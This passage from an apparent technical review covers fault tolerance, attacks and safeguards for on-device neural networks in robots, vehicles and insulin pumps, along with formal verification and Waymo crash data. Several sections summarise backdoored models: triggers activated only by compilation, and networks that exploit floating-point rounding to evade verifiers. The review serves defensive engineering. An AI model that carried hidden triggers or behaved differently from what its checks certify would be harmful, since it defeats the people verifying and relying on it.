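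The chosen bit flips are a poor guide to the effects of cosmic rays, since a natural fault would almost never hit those bits. They represent an attack by someone who knows the model's weights and can change them in memory. In the physical trials, a collaborator wrote the changed values into the model, so the trials show the effects of such corruption but didn't test how easily an attacker could cause it.

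### Protection and its cost

Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to each group of 64 data bits, which lets it correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because this kind of memory cannot correct them. But it would normally detect two flips in the same group, and it would correct them if they were in different groups. A car with such memory would therefore be more likely to stop the program than to drive on with corrupted weights.

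Error correction does not protect the arithmetic circuits. On an older GPU, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that it reduced silent errors in three networks by only 14% to 22%, and hardly reduced the errors that changed a result. It also raised the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30%, partly because the program stops when a double bit flip is detected. A crash may still be better than a wrong command if the machine can stop safely.

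A range check limits each layer's outputs to the range seen during calibration. It adds little overhead and catches errors that produce values around 10³⁸. However, it misses most bit flips in 8-bit weights, and too narrow a range can cut off a correct but unusual value.

Checksums can verify a layer's arithmetic. Suppose a layer has the weight rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and receives the inputs 5 and 6. The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a fault turns 39 into 103, the sums no longer match. Integer arithmetic like this has no rounding, so the comparison is exact. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested this kind of check on 8-bit arithmetic in a data-centre GPU. One version detected all 60 injected faults. The software repaired 59 of the results exactly and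 recalculated the other.

Running the whole network twice and comparing the outputs catches more kinds of error but takes twice the time or twice the hardware. The optimized π0.5 that took 44 ms on a Thor would take 88 ms to run twice on the same device. A mismatch does not show which result is right, so designers use three copies and a majority vote when the system must keep running. Even three runs will agree on the wrong answer if they all read the same corrupted weight.

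Protecting only part of a model takes less memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that simple check bytes for all seven billion of OpenVLA's 8-bit weights would take about 0.9 GB. Protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% of the weights kept OpenVLA's success rate at 80% after three newly chosen bit flips and 60% after 100. The same approach failed for π0, even when it covered 14% of the part that generates actions.

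### Dirt, glare, miscalibration and dropped frames

A working computer can still receive bad data. Dirt on a lens hides the same part of every image, so waiting for the next one doesn't help. Glare can turn part of an image white, but it usually passes when the machine turns. Miscalibration leaves the image looking normal, but if a knock turns a camera by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, an object 20 m away appears 35 cm to the side of its true position.

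Yuan and Kurdahi report what happens when the simulated car's software loses camera frames. The table gives the share of successful runs for driving software with separate perception, planning and control:

| Frames dropped | Sharp curve | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

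The cameras deliver ten frames a second, so after one is lost the newest picture can be 0.2 seconds old instead of 0.1. A car approaching at 10 m/s moves two metres in 0.2 seconds. Lost frames affect overtaking most, probably because it depends most on where other vehicles are at each moment. Testing only vehicle following would have made the system look robust.

To test the effects of dirt, weather and glare, researchers mostly alter recorded images. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a set of 350,751 such images from a small robot's camera, with motion blur, ice, rain, fog, backlight, lens distortion and camera failures. Researchers can use these images to find which conditions make a detector fail, but artificial fog may differ from real fog.

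### Altered objects and false sensor signals

Attackers can cause similar errors without touching the machine. A printed pattern on a sign or a piece of clothing can make a network miss the object or take it for something else. Academic researchers have often reported high success rates, usually from tests against a single network that they had in their laboratory.

Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition of several commercial cars in 2025. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than earlier papers suggested. One reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign has to work in every frame. If the sticker works in 90% of frames and the car takes 20 pictures, the chance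 of hiding the sign throughout is about 12%, assuming the frames are independent. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection may be enough.

False signals can also deceive sensors directly. In 2025, researchers at Keio University and the University of California, Irvine reported using laser light to make objects disappear from the lidar data of a car driving at 60 km/h. Outside the laboratory, the most common attack of this kind is on satellite navigation. False position signals have disrupted ships and aircraft around the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean. These signals deceive the receiver, so the attack doesn't depend on a neural network.

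### Tampered models and compilers

A company that downloads a trained model has to trust whoever made it. A tampered model can behave normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng et al., 2025) showed that such a trigger can stay inactive until the company compiles the model. The attack exploits the tiny rounding differences that ordinary compilation causes, so it works with an unmodified compiler. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect on any of six models, and four detection tools found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and decisions on normal inputs stayed the same.

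Testing the compiled program is therefore necessary but not enough, because ordinary test images would not contain the trigger. The researchers also found natural triggers in 31 of 100 popular models with no known tampering. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the search started from inputs on which the model was almost undecided between two answers. The main experiments used a server processor and a desktop GPU, not embedded boards.

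### Physical and wireless access

An attacker with physical access to the machine can interfere with its electronics. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) reports that brief disturbances of the supply voltage made a drone's flight controller reset or, in some cases, malfunction in ways an attacker could exploit. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) disturbed a Jetson running a VLA model, and the robot arm it controlled lunged toward the operator.

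Attacks like these need equipment and time next to the machine, whereas a flaw in a wireless connection can be much easier to exploit. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed such a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up function of several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 humanoid. Anyone within radio range could take full control, and an infected robot could in principle infect others nearby. The robots all used the same built-in keys, so what an attacker learned from one worked on the rest. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems.

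In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, drove them around and shouted insults through their speakers. The company blamed reused passwords. The attacks known from ordinary use look more like this than like stickers or chosen bit flips. Widely reported attacks of this kind did not need to fool a neural network, because control of the software already gave the attacker control of the motors. Laboratory success rates apply to attackers who already have the necessary knowledge and access, and do not measure how many people have both or would bother to use them.

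Running the model on the device prevents some attacks. Attackers cannot intercept camera images on their way to a server or alter the commands that come back, and jamming the radio does not stop inference. Nor can they break into an inference server and immediately send false commands to a whole fleet. But an attacker who compromises the maker's update server can still distribute a tampered model to every machine, and remote-control functions need protection wherever the model runs.

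Because the device stores a copy of the model, a buyer or thief can try to extract the weights and use them to design attacks on every machine with the same model. Makers can make this harder by encrypting the stored model, disabling debugging ports, giving each device its own keys and letting it start only software with a valid digital signature. These protections must last as long as the machine does, but a robot that is rarely online may go months without a security update.

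## Mathematical proofs and run-time safeguards

Researchers cannot inject every possible fault. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the machine, which may differ from the real machine. Engineers therefore also use run-time monitors, separate components that check the machine while it operates and can trigger a fallback.

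### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It then chooses "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated scores for these five options in advance and stored them in a table of hundreds of gigabytes.

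*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that thinning out the table reduced it to just over 2 GB, which was still too much for existing certified aircraft computers. Certifying new ones is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to reproduce the table's 600 million scores needed only 2.4 MB.

The two best options often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. With ordinary training, the network reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turning advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they favoured the wrong option raised this to 90% to 94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the thinned-out table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

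Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so even millions of simulated encounters leave some untested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties covering some whole ranges of inputs for a later version of the collision-avoidance system, which divides the work among 45 small networks. For example, they proved that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network never reports "clear of conflict".

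Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and postpones deciding the state of each unit for as long as it can. Each decision narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and after deciding about a tenth of the units, the program could often work out the rest. If no combination allows a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

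The proof of the head-on property covered 42 networks and took just under eight hours. Seven of the ten properties held on every network for which the program finished. An eighth failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the researchers judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The search for another property ran out of time. The search for the remaining property found a real error, an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

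These proofs are narrower than they sound. The head-on property covers aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of three degrees per second to help much. The proof rules out an absurd answer but does not establish that the advice prevents collisions. To establish that, researchers would also have to model how the aircraft move after each advisory, which Katz and colleagues left for later.

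### Larger networks

Newer verification programs mostly combine quick bounds with splitting the problem into cases. For example, suppose a tiny network adds max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1. Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the quick bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays within the limit. If the program treats positive and negative *x* separately, one part is always zero, and the bound falls to 1 in both cases. Graphics processors can calculate many such bounds at once.

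Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, 2025) and 13 programs in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. Some of these questions had originally taken days to settle.

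| Networks in the 2026 competition | Questions settled by the best program |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 units each | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector, 52 by 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
| Image classifiers, questions partly chosen for difficulty | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with one-bit weights | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

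In the last row, no program proved any traffic-sign classifier robust for any test image, which is discouraging for vehicles. Even VGG16 has less than a third as many parameters as the smallest VLA model in VLA-HWBench.

The programs can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Vibecheck, which came second and which its makers call "vibe-coded" (written with AI), had no such failures. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

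Stating what to prove is the harder problem for cameras. Nobody has a formula for "every picture that contains a person", so researchers usually prove that small changes to a particular picture leave the label the same. One benchmark in the competition covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, and the best programs settled 99 of its 100 questions. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The one-degree knock in the earlier example of a miscalibrated camera is 4,000 times as large as that rotation.

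### Proofs over real numbers and programs that round

Most of these proofs assume exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after each operation. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee Reluplex's results, because it also rounds in its own calculations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that refuted a verifier's claims about a trained network.

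Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that deliberately exploit the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. With 32-bit numbers it is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. A single unit that computes this sum can therefore detect the number format and switch on different behaviour. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed this kind of backdoor. Another network behaved differently when the same graphics processor handled ten images at a time instead of one, because this changed the order of additions.

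A quick accuracy test on the actual device would expose a network that gets nearly everything wrong, but probably not one that does so only when a rare trigger appears, as with the compiler backdoor described earlier.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a partial reply. The method in this paper starts from the margin *m* between the scores of the two best classes. If the margin can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than ε can alter the label as long as

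*m* > *L* × ε

Murray looked for images that broke this guarantee on three normally trained networks and found none at the usual values of ε, only for changes of about two millionths or less. But an attacker who can alter the weights can cause violations at larger values by adding a million to every unit in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. This leaves the exact result almost unchanged but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. A digit classifier altered this way was still 98.33% accurate, but 24 of 9,549 guarantees were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% were false.

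To account for rounding error, Murray calculates an upper limit on it and requires the margin to exceed *L* × ε by at least that much. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and works for simple, fully connected networks. A computer has checked the proofs of the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified.

Another remedy is to make the arithmetic predictable. Szász and colleagues point out that a proof can hold for the deployed program if the order of operations is fixed and known. They also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers. This fits the earlier finding that two Raspberry Pis gave identical 8-bit results. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) reports that, for the usual kind of property, checking a quantized network is in the same broad class of difficulty as checking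 one over exact numbers. This is encouraging in theory, but it does not mean that existing verification programs are fast enough.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the available tools could not handle the scale of verifying a network's actual C code, including the rounding. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) consider the existing remedies far too inefficient for practical use. Their approach calculates the most significant digits first and stops as soon as the answer is certain. A ReLU, for instance, often needs only the sign of a number. In one test network, the first block of digits was enough to decide 99.6% of comparisons in the convolution layers. The method is slow in software, and the special hardware for it is unfinished.

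A proof about a 32-bit model does not apply to its 8-bit version, because the two compute different functions. The proof also does not cover errors caused by a bit flip in memory or a dirty camera lens.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers can limit the harm a complex controller can do without proving that it is safe. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine until a monitor triggers a switch to a simple, trusted one. (The simplex algorithm inside Reluplex is unrelated.) Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

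The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still save the situation. For a mobile robot whose simple controller just brakes, the switching distance is more than the braking distance. The robot keeps moving during the monitor's own delay, and in the worst case the complex controller speeds up during that time. Let *v* be the speed, *T* the total delay, *A* the greatest possible acceleration, *b* the braking deceleration and *m* a margin for measurement error. The monitor must switch when the distance to the obstacle is no more than

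*vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) + *m*

The earlier warehouse vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and, in this example, can accelerate at 0.5 m/s². The laser reading may be 50 ms old, and because the monitor checks every 50 ms, it may respond to the critical moment up to 50 ms late. Its calculation takes 20 ms and the brakes take 80 ms to respond. These delays add up to a *T* of 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle can cover 0.31 m and reach 1.6 m/s. It then needs 1.28 m to brake, so with a margin of 0.1 m, the monitor has to switch at 1.69 m.

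A monitor based only on the braking distance at the original speed would switch at 1.13 m, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at almost 1 m/s. If a person might walk towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s during the 1.8 seconds it takes to stop, the switching distance grows to about 4.6 m.

The rule does not depend on the complex model's latency. When the vehicle relied on a model with a latency of 1.4 seconds to detect a stationary obstacle, it needed 3.2 m to stop. With the monitor, it needs about half that distance. A slow model will still trigger the monitor more often, and each intervention delays the vehicle. To keep the vehicle from repeatedly braking and starting, the monitor should return control only when the distance is clearly larger than the braking threshold, say 2.5 m.

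The guarantee depends on the numbers in the rule. An oil patch that halves the deceleration doubles the braking distance to 2.56 m. A laser scanner at ankle height does not detect a tabletop, and it may miss a glass door. The monitor also needs a bound on its worst-case execution time, which engineers can find for such a short program.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does not intervene until the last moment, when it overrides the complex controller completely, whereas a control barrier function can correct each command only as much as safety requires. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada presented a widely used form of control barrier functions in 2014, with adaptive cruise control as an example.

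The engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. Every command must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The machine may use up its safety margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If the condition always holds and *h* starts out positive, *h* never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot moves straight towards a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away. At distance *d*, the margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5, and it shrinks at the robot's speed *v*. The condition becomes

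*v* ≤ α × (*d* − 0.5)

With α = 0.6 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 3 m from the wall, 0.9 m/s at 2 m and 0.3 m/s at 1 m. If the model outputs a command of 1.5 m/s at 2 m, the software reduces it to 0.9 m/s, but it leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged.

α must be small enough that the robot never has to brake harder than it can. With α = 0.6, it never has to brake at more than 0.9 m/s², which is within its limit of 1 m/s². With α = 2, it could continue at full speed until 1.25 m from the wall, but would then have to brake at 3 m/s². It can't, so it would enter the forbidden half metre. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in the margin, so that *h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/(2*b*). The condition then requires full braking at *h* = 0, much like a Simplex switch. They also have to subtract the distance the robot covers during the delay, because the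 proof holds only if the measurements are up to date.

A robot that moves in several directions needs one such inequality for each obstacle. Software looks for a command that satisfies all of them and is as close as possible to the model's output. This is usually a small optimisation problem that an embedded computer can solve many times a second. Sometimes no command satisfies them all, for example when vehicles approach from the front and the rear, and the robot then needs another fallback.

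A suitable *h* is hard to find for complicated machines, so some researchers train a neural network for a similar purpose and then verify it. The 2026 competition included 12 of these verification problems, from control tasks with two to six variables. Three programs settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. A learned safety function therefore needs checking as much as a learned controller does.

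### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Distance checks do not help when a model produces the wrong output for a camera image. Such errors are more likely under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. Some monitors therefore estimate how much an input differs from the training data. A common method is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct normal images, and to raise an alarm when a reconstruction is poor. Another method compares the model's internal activations with those for the training images. The simplest method treats low model confidence as a warning.

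In 2021 Michael Yuhas and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ran a neural network that detects unfamiliar images on a Duckiebot, a small educational robot car with an embedded computer. An alarm from the detector triggered an emergency stop, and the robot stopped successfully in 87.5% of trials. This figure does not measure false alarms, which would interrupt a machine's work unnecessarily.

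Researchers often compare detectors at a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass. The other 5% cause false alarms, an average of one per second at 20 images a second. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.0014% per image, and a threshold that lenient lets more unfamiliar images through. Requiring three alarms in a row removes isolated errors but adds a tenth of a second, in which the warehouse vehicle moves another 15 cm. It also does little to prevent false alarms from a harmless change that stays in view, such as a new poster.

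*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. If a detector caught 87.5% of those mistakes, it would still miss 12 or 13 a day.

Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs give weaker assurance than a geometric check because unfamiliar does not mean dangerous. A pallet in a new colour is unfamiliar but harmless, while a person stepping out from behind a familiar shelf may get a normal score. A laser scanner measures distance, which determines whether the robot can stop in time, and its error has a known range under stated conditions. The threshold for an unfamiliarity score comes from a sample of test images, and an input unlike any of them can still get a normal score. The network's confidence is also a weak signal because it comes from the same network whose error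 it is supposed to reveal, and quantization can change it.

These detectors are still useful for problems that geometric checks can't detect, such as a robot mistaking one medicine for another. Slowing down or asking a person for help is often a sensible response to an alarm, since it is less disruptive than an emergency stop when the alarm is false.

### Machines with no simple safe state

All of these safeguards need something safe to fall back on. The autonomous forklift described earlier can stand still, but stopping or cutting the power can be dangerous for other machines.

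A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a 60 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 410 joules, as much as a 5 kg toolbox dropped from more than 8 m. It is safer for the robot to kneel or sit before losing power, but its motors, sensors and balance software must keep working for a few more seconds to do this. An emergency-stop button that cuts the power at once would prevent the robot from lowering itself. But if the balance software has failed, or an arm is crushing someone, cutting the power at once may still do less harm.

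A drone 30 m up that switches off its motors hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds at roughly 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Descending at 2 m/s takes 15 seconds and requires power, balance and a clear place to land. Hovering gives the drone time to find one but drains the battery, and flying home requires navigation, which may be what failed. A designer therefore needs several fallbacks in order of preference, with a battery reserve for the last one. Separating the balance controller from the vision computer, as in the 27-gram drone, at least lets the drone descend when the vision model crashes.

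On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, which may be farther than the driver can see around a bend. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually better, but the car must keep detecting traffic and steering for many seconds after the fault, so it needs backup sensors, computing and steering. Pulling over can also cause harm, as it did in the Cruise crash in San Francisco in 2023.

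An insulin pump has no fallback that is safe in every situation. For a person with type 1 diabetes, too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Stopping the pump can also be dangerous, because pumps normally deliver only fast-acting insulin, and without it the person can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. If the automatic controller fails, a common fallback is the steady background dose that the person and their doctor set in advance. That dose can be harmful if blood sugar is already falling, in which case the pump should pause. If the glucose sensor fails, the software lacks the measurement it needs to choose between the background dose and a pause. It can sound an alarm so that the person checks their blood sugar by hand, but at night they may sleep through it.

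## Fleet records and clinical trials

Robot trials are usually too short to measure rare harm. Fleet records cover millions of hours of daily use, but they don't separate the things that affect safety, from the sensors to the weather. A controlled trial can change one part of a machine and keep the rest the same.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their crash and mileage data. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent, but this figure is based on only about three crashes, compared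 with 58 expected for human drivers.

The totals include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. The reduction depends strongly on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
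| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the expected total but 48% of Waymo's. They include crashes in which another car hits a Waymo from behind, which a faster computer in the Waymo would seldom prevent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers an earlier 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board, lists only one front-to-rear crash in which the Waymo struck the vehicle ahead, and that crash was simulated.

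### How Waymo calculates the human crash rate

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's analysts start with police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, to match how Waymo's own rate is calculated. If two cars each drive 100 miles and collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

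The next adjustment is for location, because a taxi service drives more in busy districts. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two elsewhere. If they drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, their average rate is three. A taxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles there should be compared with a rate of five. If the fleet's own rate is one, the adjustment raises its estimated reduction in injury crashes from 67% to 80%.

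Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The 32% estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities. However, Waymo found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, without making any such correction.

Some differences remain. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but an airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and many drive older cars, though the age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles,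 injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% less frequent than for all drivers and 90% less frequent than for drivers of newer cars.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits another car, the crash does not count, because police records would not list the Waymo as a crashed vehicle. Cars that block a street without causing a collision are not counted either.

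Serious crashes are the least certain category. Waymo confirms them from police reports and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get a report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has made its own comparison, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed with the federal road-safety regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and judged case by case whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads met this standard.

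Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results by city agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' rate. Part of the difference probably arises because Waymo avoids minor crashes less well than serious ones. An earlier paper from Waymo, summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The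 researchers' judgments about which crashes people would report also affect the total much more than they affect the injury count.

IIHS's result is good evidence that Waymo did not get its figure by choosing a convenient benchmark. But the check is not fully independent, because both comparisons use crashes Waymo reported and miles it counted. The law requires the crash reports, but Waymo provides the mileage voluntarily.

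### Why the record cannot isolate on-device inference

The 82% figure is for Waymo's whole transport service. Its cars have no human driver who might drink, text or fall asleep, and Waymo designs them to obey speed limits. These advantages would remain even if the cars' models ran on a distant server over a perfect connection.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says several types of sensor are indispensable because cameras alone are not enough. Waymo's record is therefore of very little use for predicting how a camera-only robot would perform. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cars run their models on board, but in unusual situations they can request information about their surroundings from a remote worker over a network. Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been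 able to expand safely.

Researchers would need two fleets with the same cars, sensors, models and streets to isolate the effect of on-device inference, with one fleet running its models on board and the other on a server. No company has an obvious reason to carry passengers in the second fleet. Simpler systems allow a closer comparison. Some cars came with automatic emergency braking and others did not, and Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where the equipped car hits the one ahead, although this figure reflects the combined effect of the sensor, the software and the brakes.

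The 182 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars already include any that late inferences, flipped bits or compression errors helped cause. Even if such faults are common, they cannot have caused more than 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in this fleet. The same faults could do much more harm in a machine with fewer sensors and no backup.

### A neural network for insulin doses

Unlike Waymo, medical researchers can change the controller and keep everything else the same. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that sets the dose. One established algorithm from the University of Virginia uses differential equations for the body's metabolism to predict blood sugar and choose a dose. This takes a lot of computing for a device the size of a pump. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the university trained a neural network to replace the algorithm, much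 as the ACAS Xu network replaced a table.

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports on a trial in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes stayed in a hotel and used two artificial pancreas controllers, a neural network and the original algorithm, in random order. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original algorithm, a difference of about 11 minutes over an 18-hour session. The network needed about a sixth of the computing.

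Because the same people used both controllers, differences between patients could not explain the result. The researchers also kept meals and activities the same, according to the trials.co registry entry, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. The participants knew which controller they had, and staff supervised them. All of them already used an automated insulin system, and the trial excluded anyone who had recently had ketoacidosis or severe low blood sugar. Fifteen people were too few to test formally whether the network was no more than slightly worse than the original controller. Both controllers ran on a research platform connected to the pump, so the trial did not test inference inside the pump itself.

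A later version is 11 KB, compared with about 3,500 KB for the version before it, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review from October 2026. This version would fit easily on an ordinary microcontroller. In an offline comparison, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and none differed when blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, the other 1% is about three doses a day. The controller can use the next glucose readings to compensate for a small error, but it cannot take back insulin it has already delivered.

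Six adults then used this version, called AIDANET, for a week of normal life. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that they spent 66.4% of the time in range, compared with 63.3% during a week with their usual treatment. They had low blood sugar 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.9%. With six people, either difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also changed more than the controller's size, because AIDANET is meant to work without the meal entries that the participants' usual systems rely on.

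Larger trials have followed. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, describes a test of AIDANET with 34 adults and adolescents at three sites and reports better blood sugar than with their usual systems. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a trial planned for 40 participants and due to end in July 2026. In the University of Virginia's *AI, Full Automation Could Expand Artificial Pancreases to More Diabetes Patients* (2025), the researchers said they would deploy neural-network systems within a couple of years. The evidence so far supports the claim that a small network can imitate a heavier controller for days, but it does not show how often the network would cause an emergency over years of use.

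### How many failure-free hours are enough

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of none in *n* hours is

*e*^(−λ*n*)

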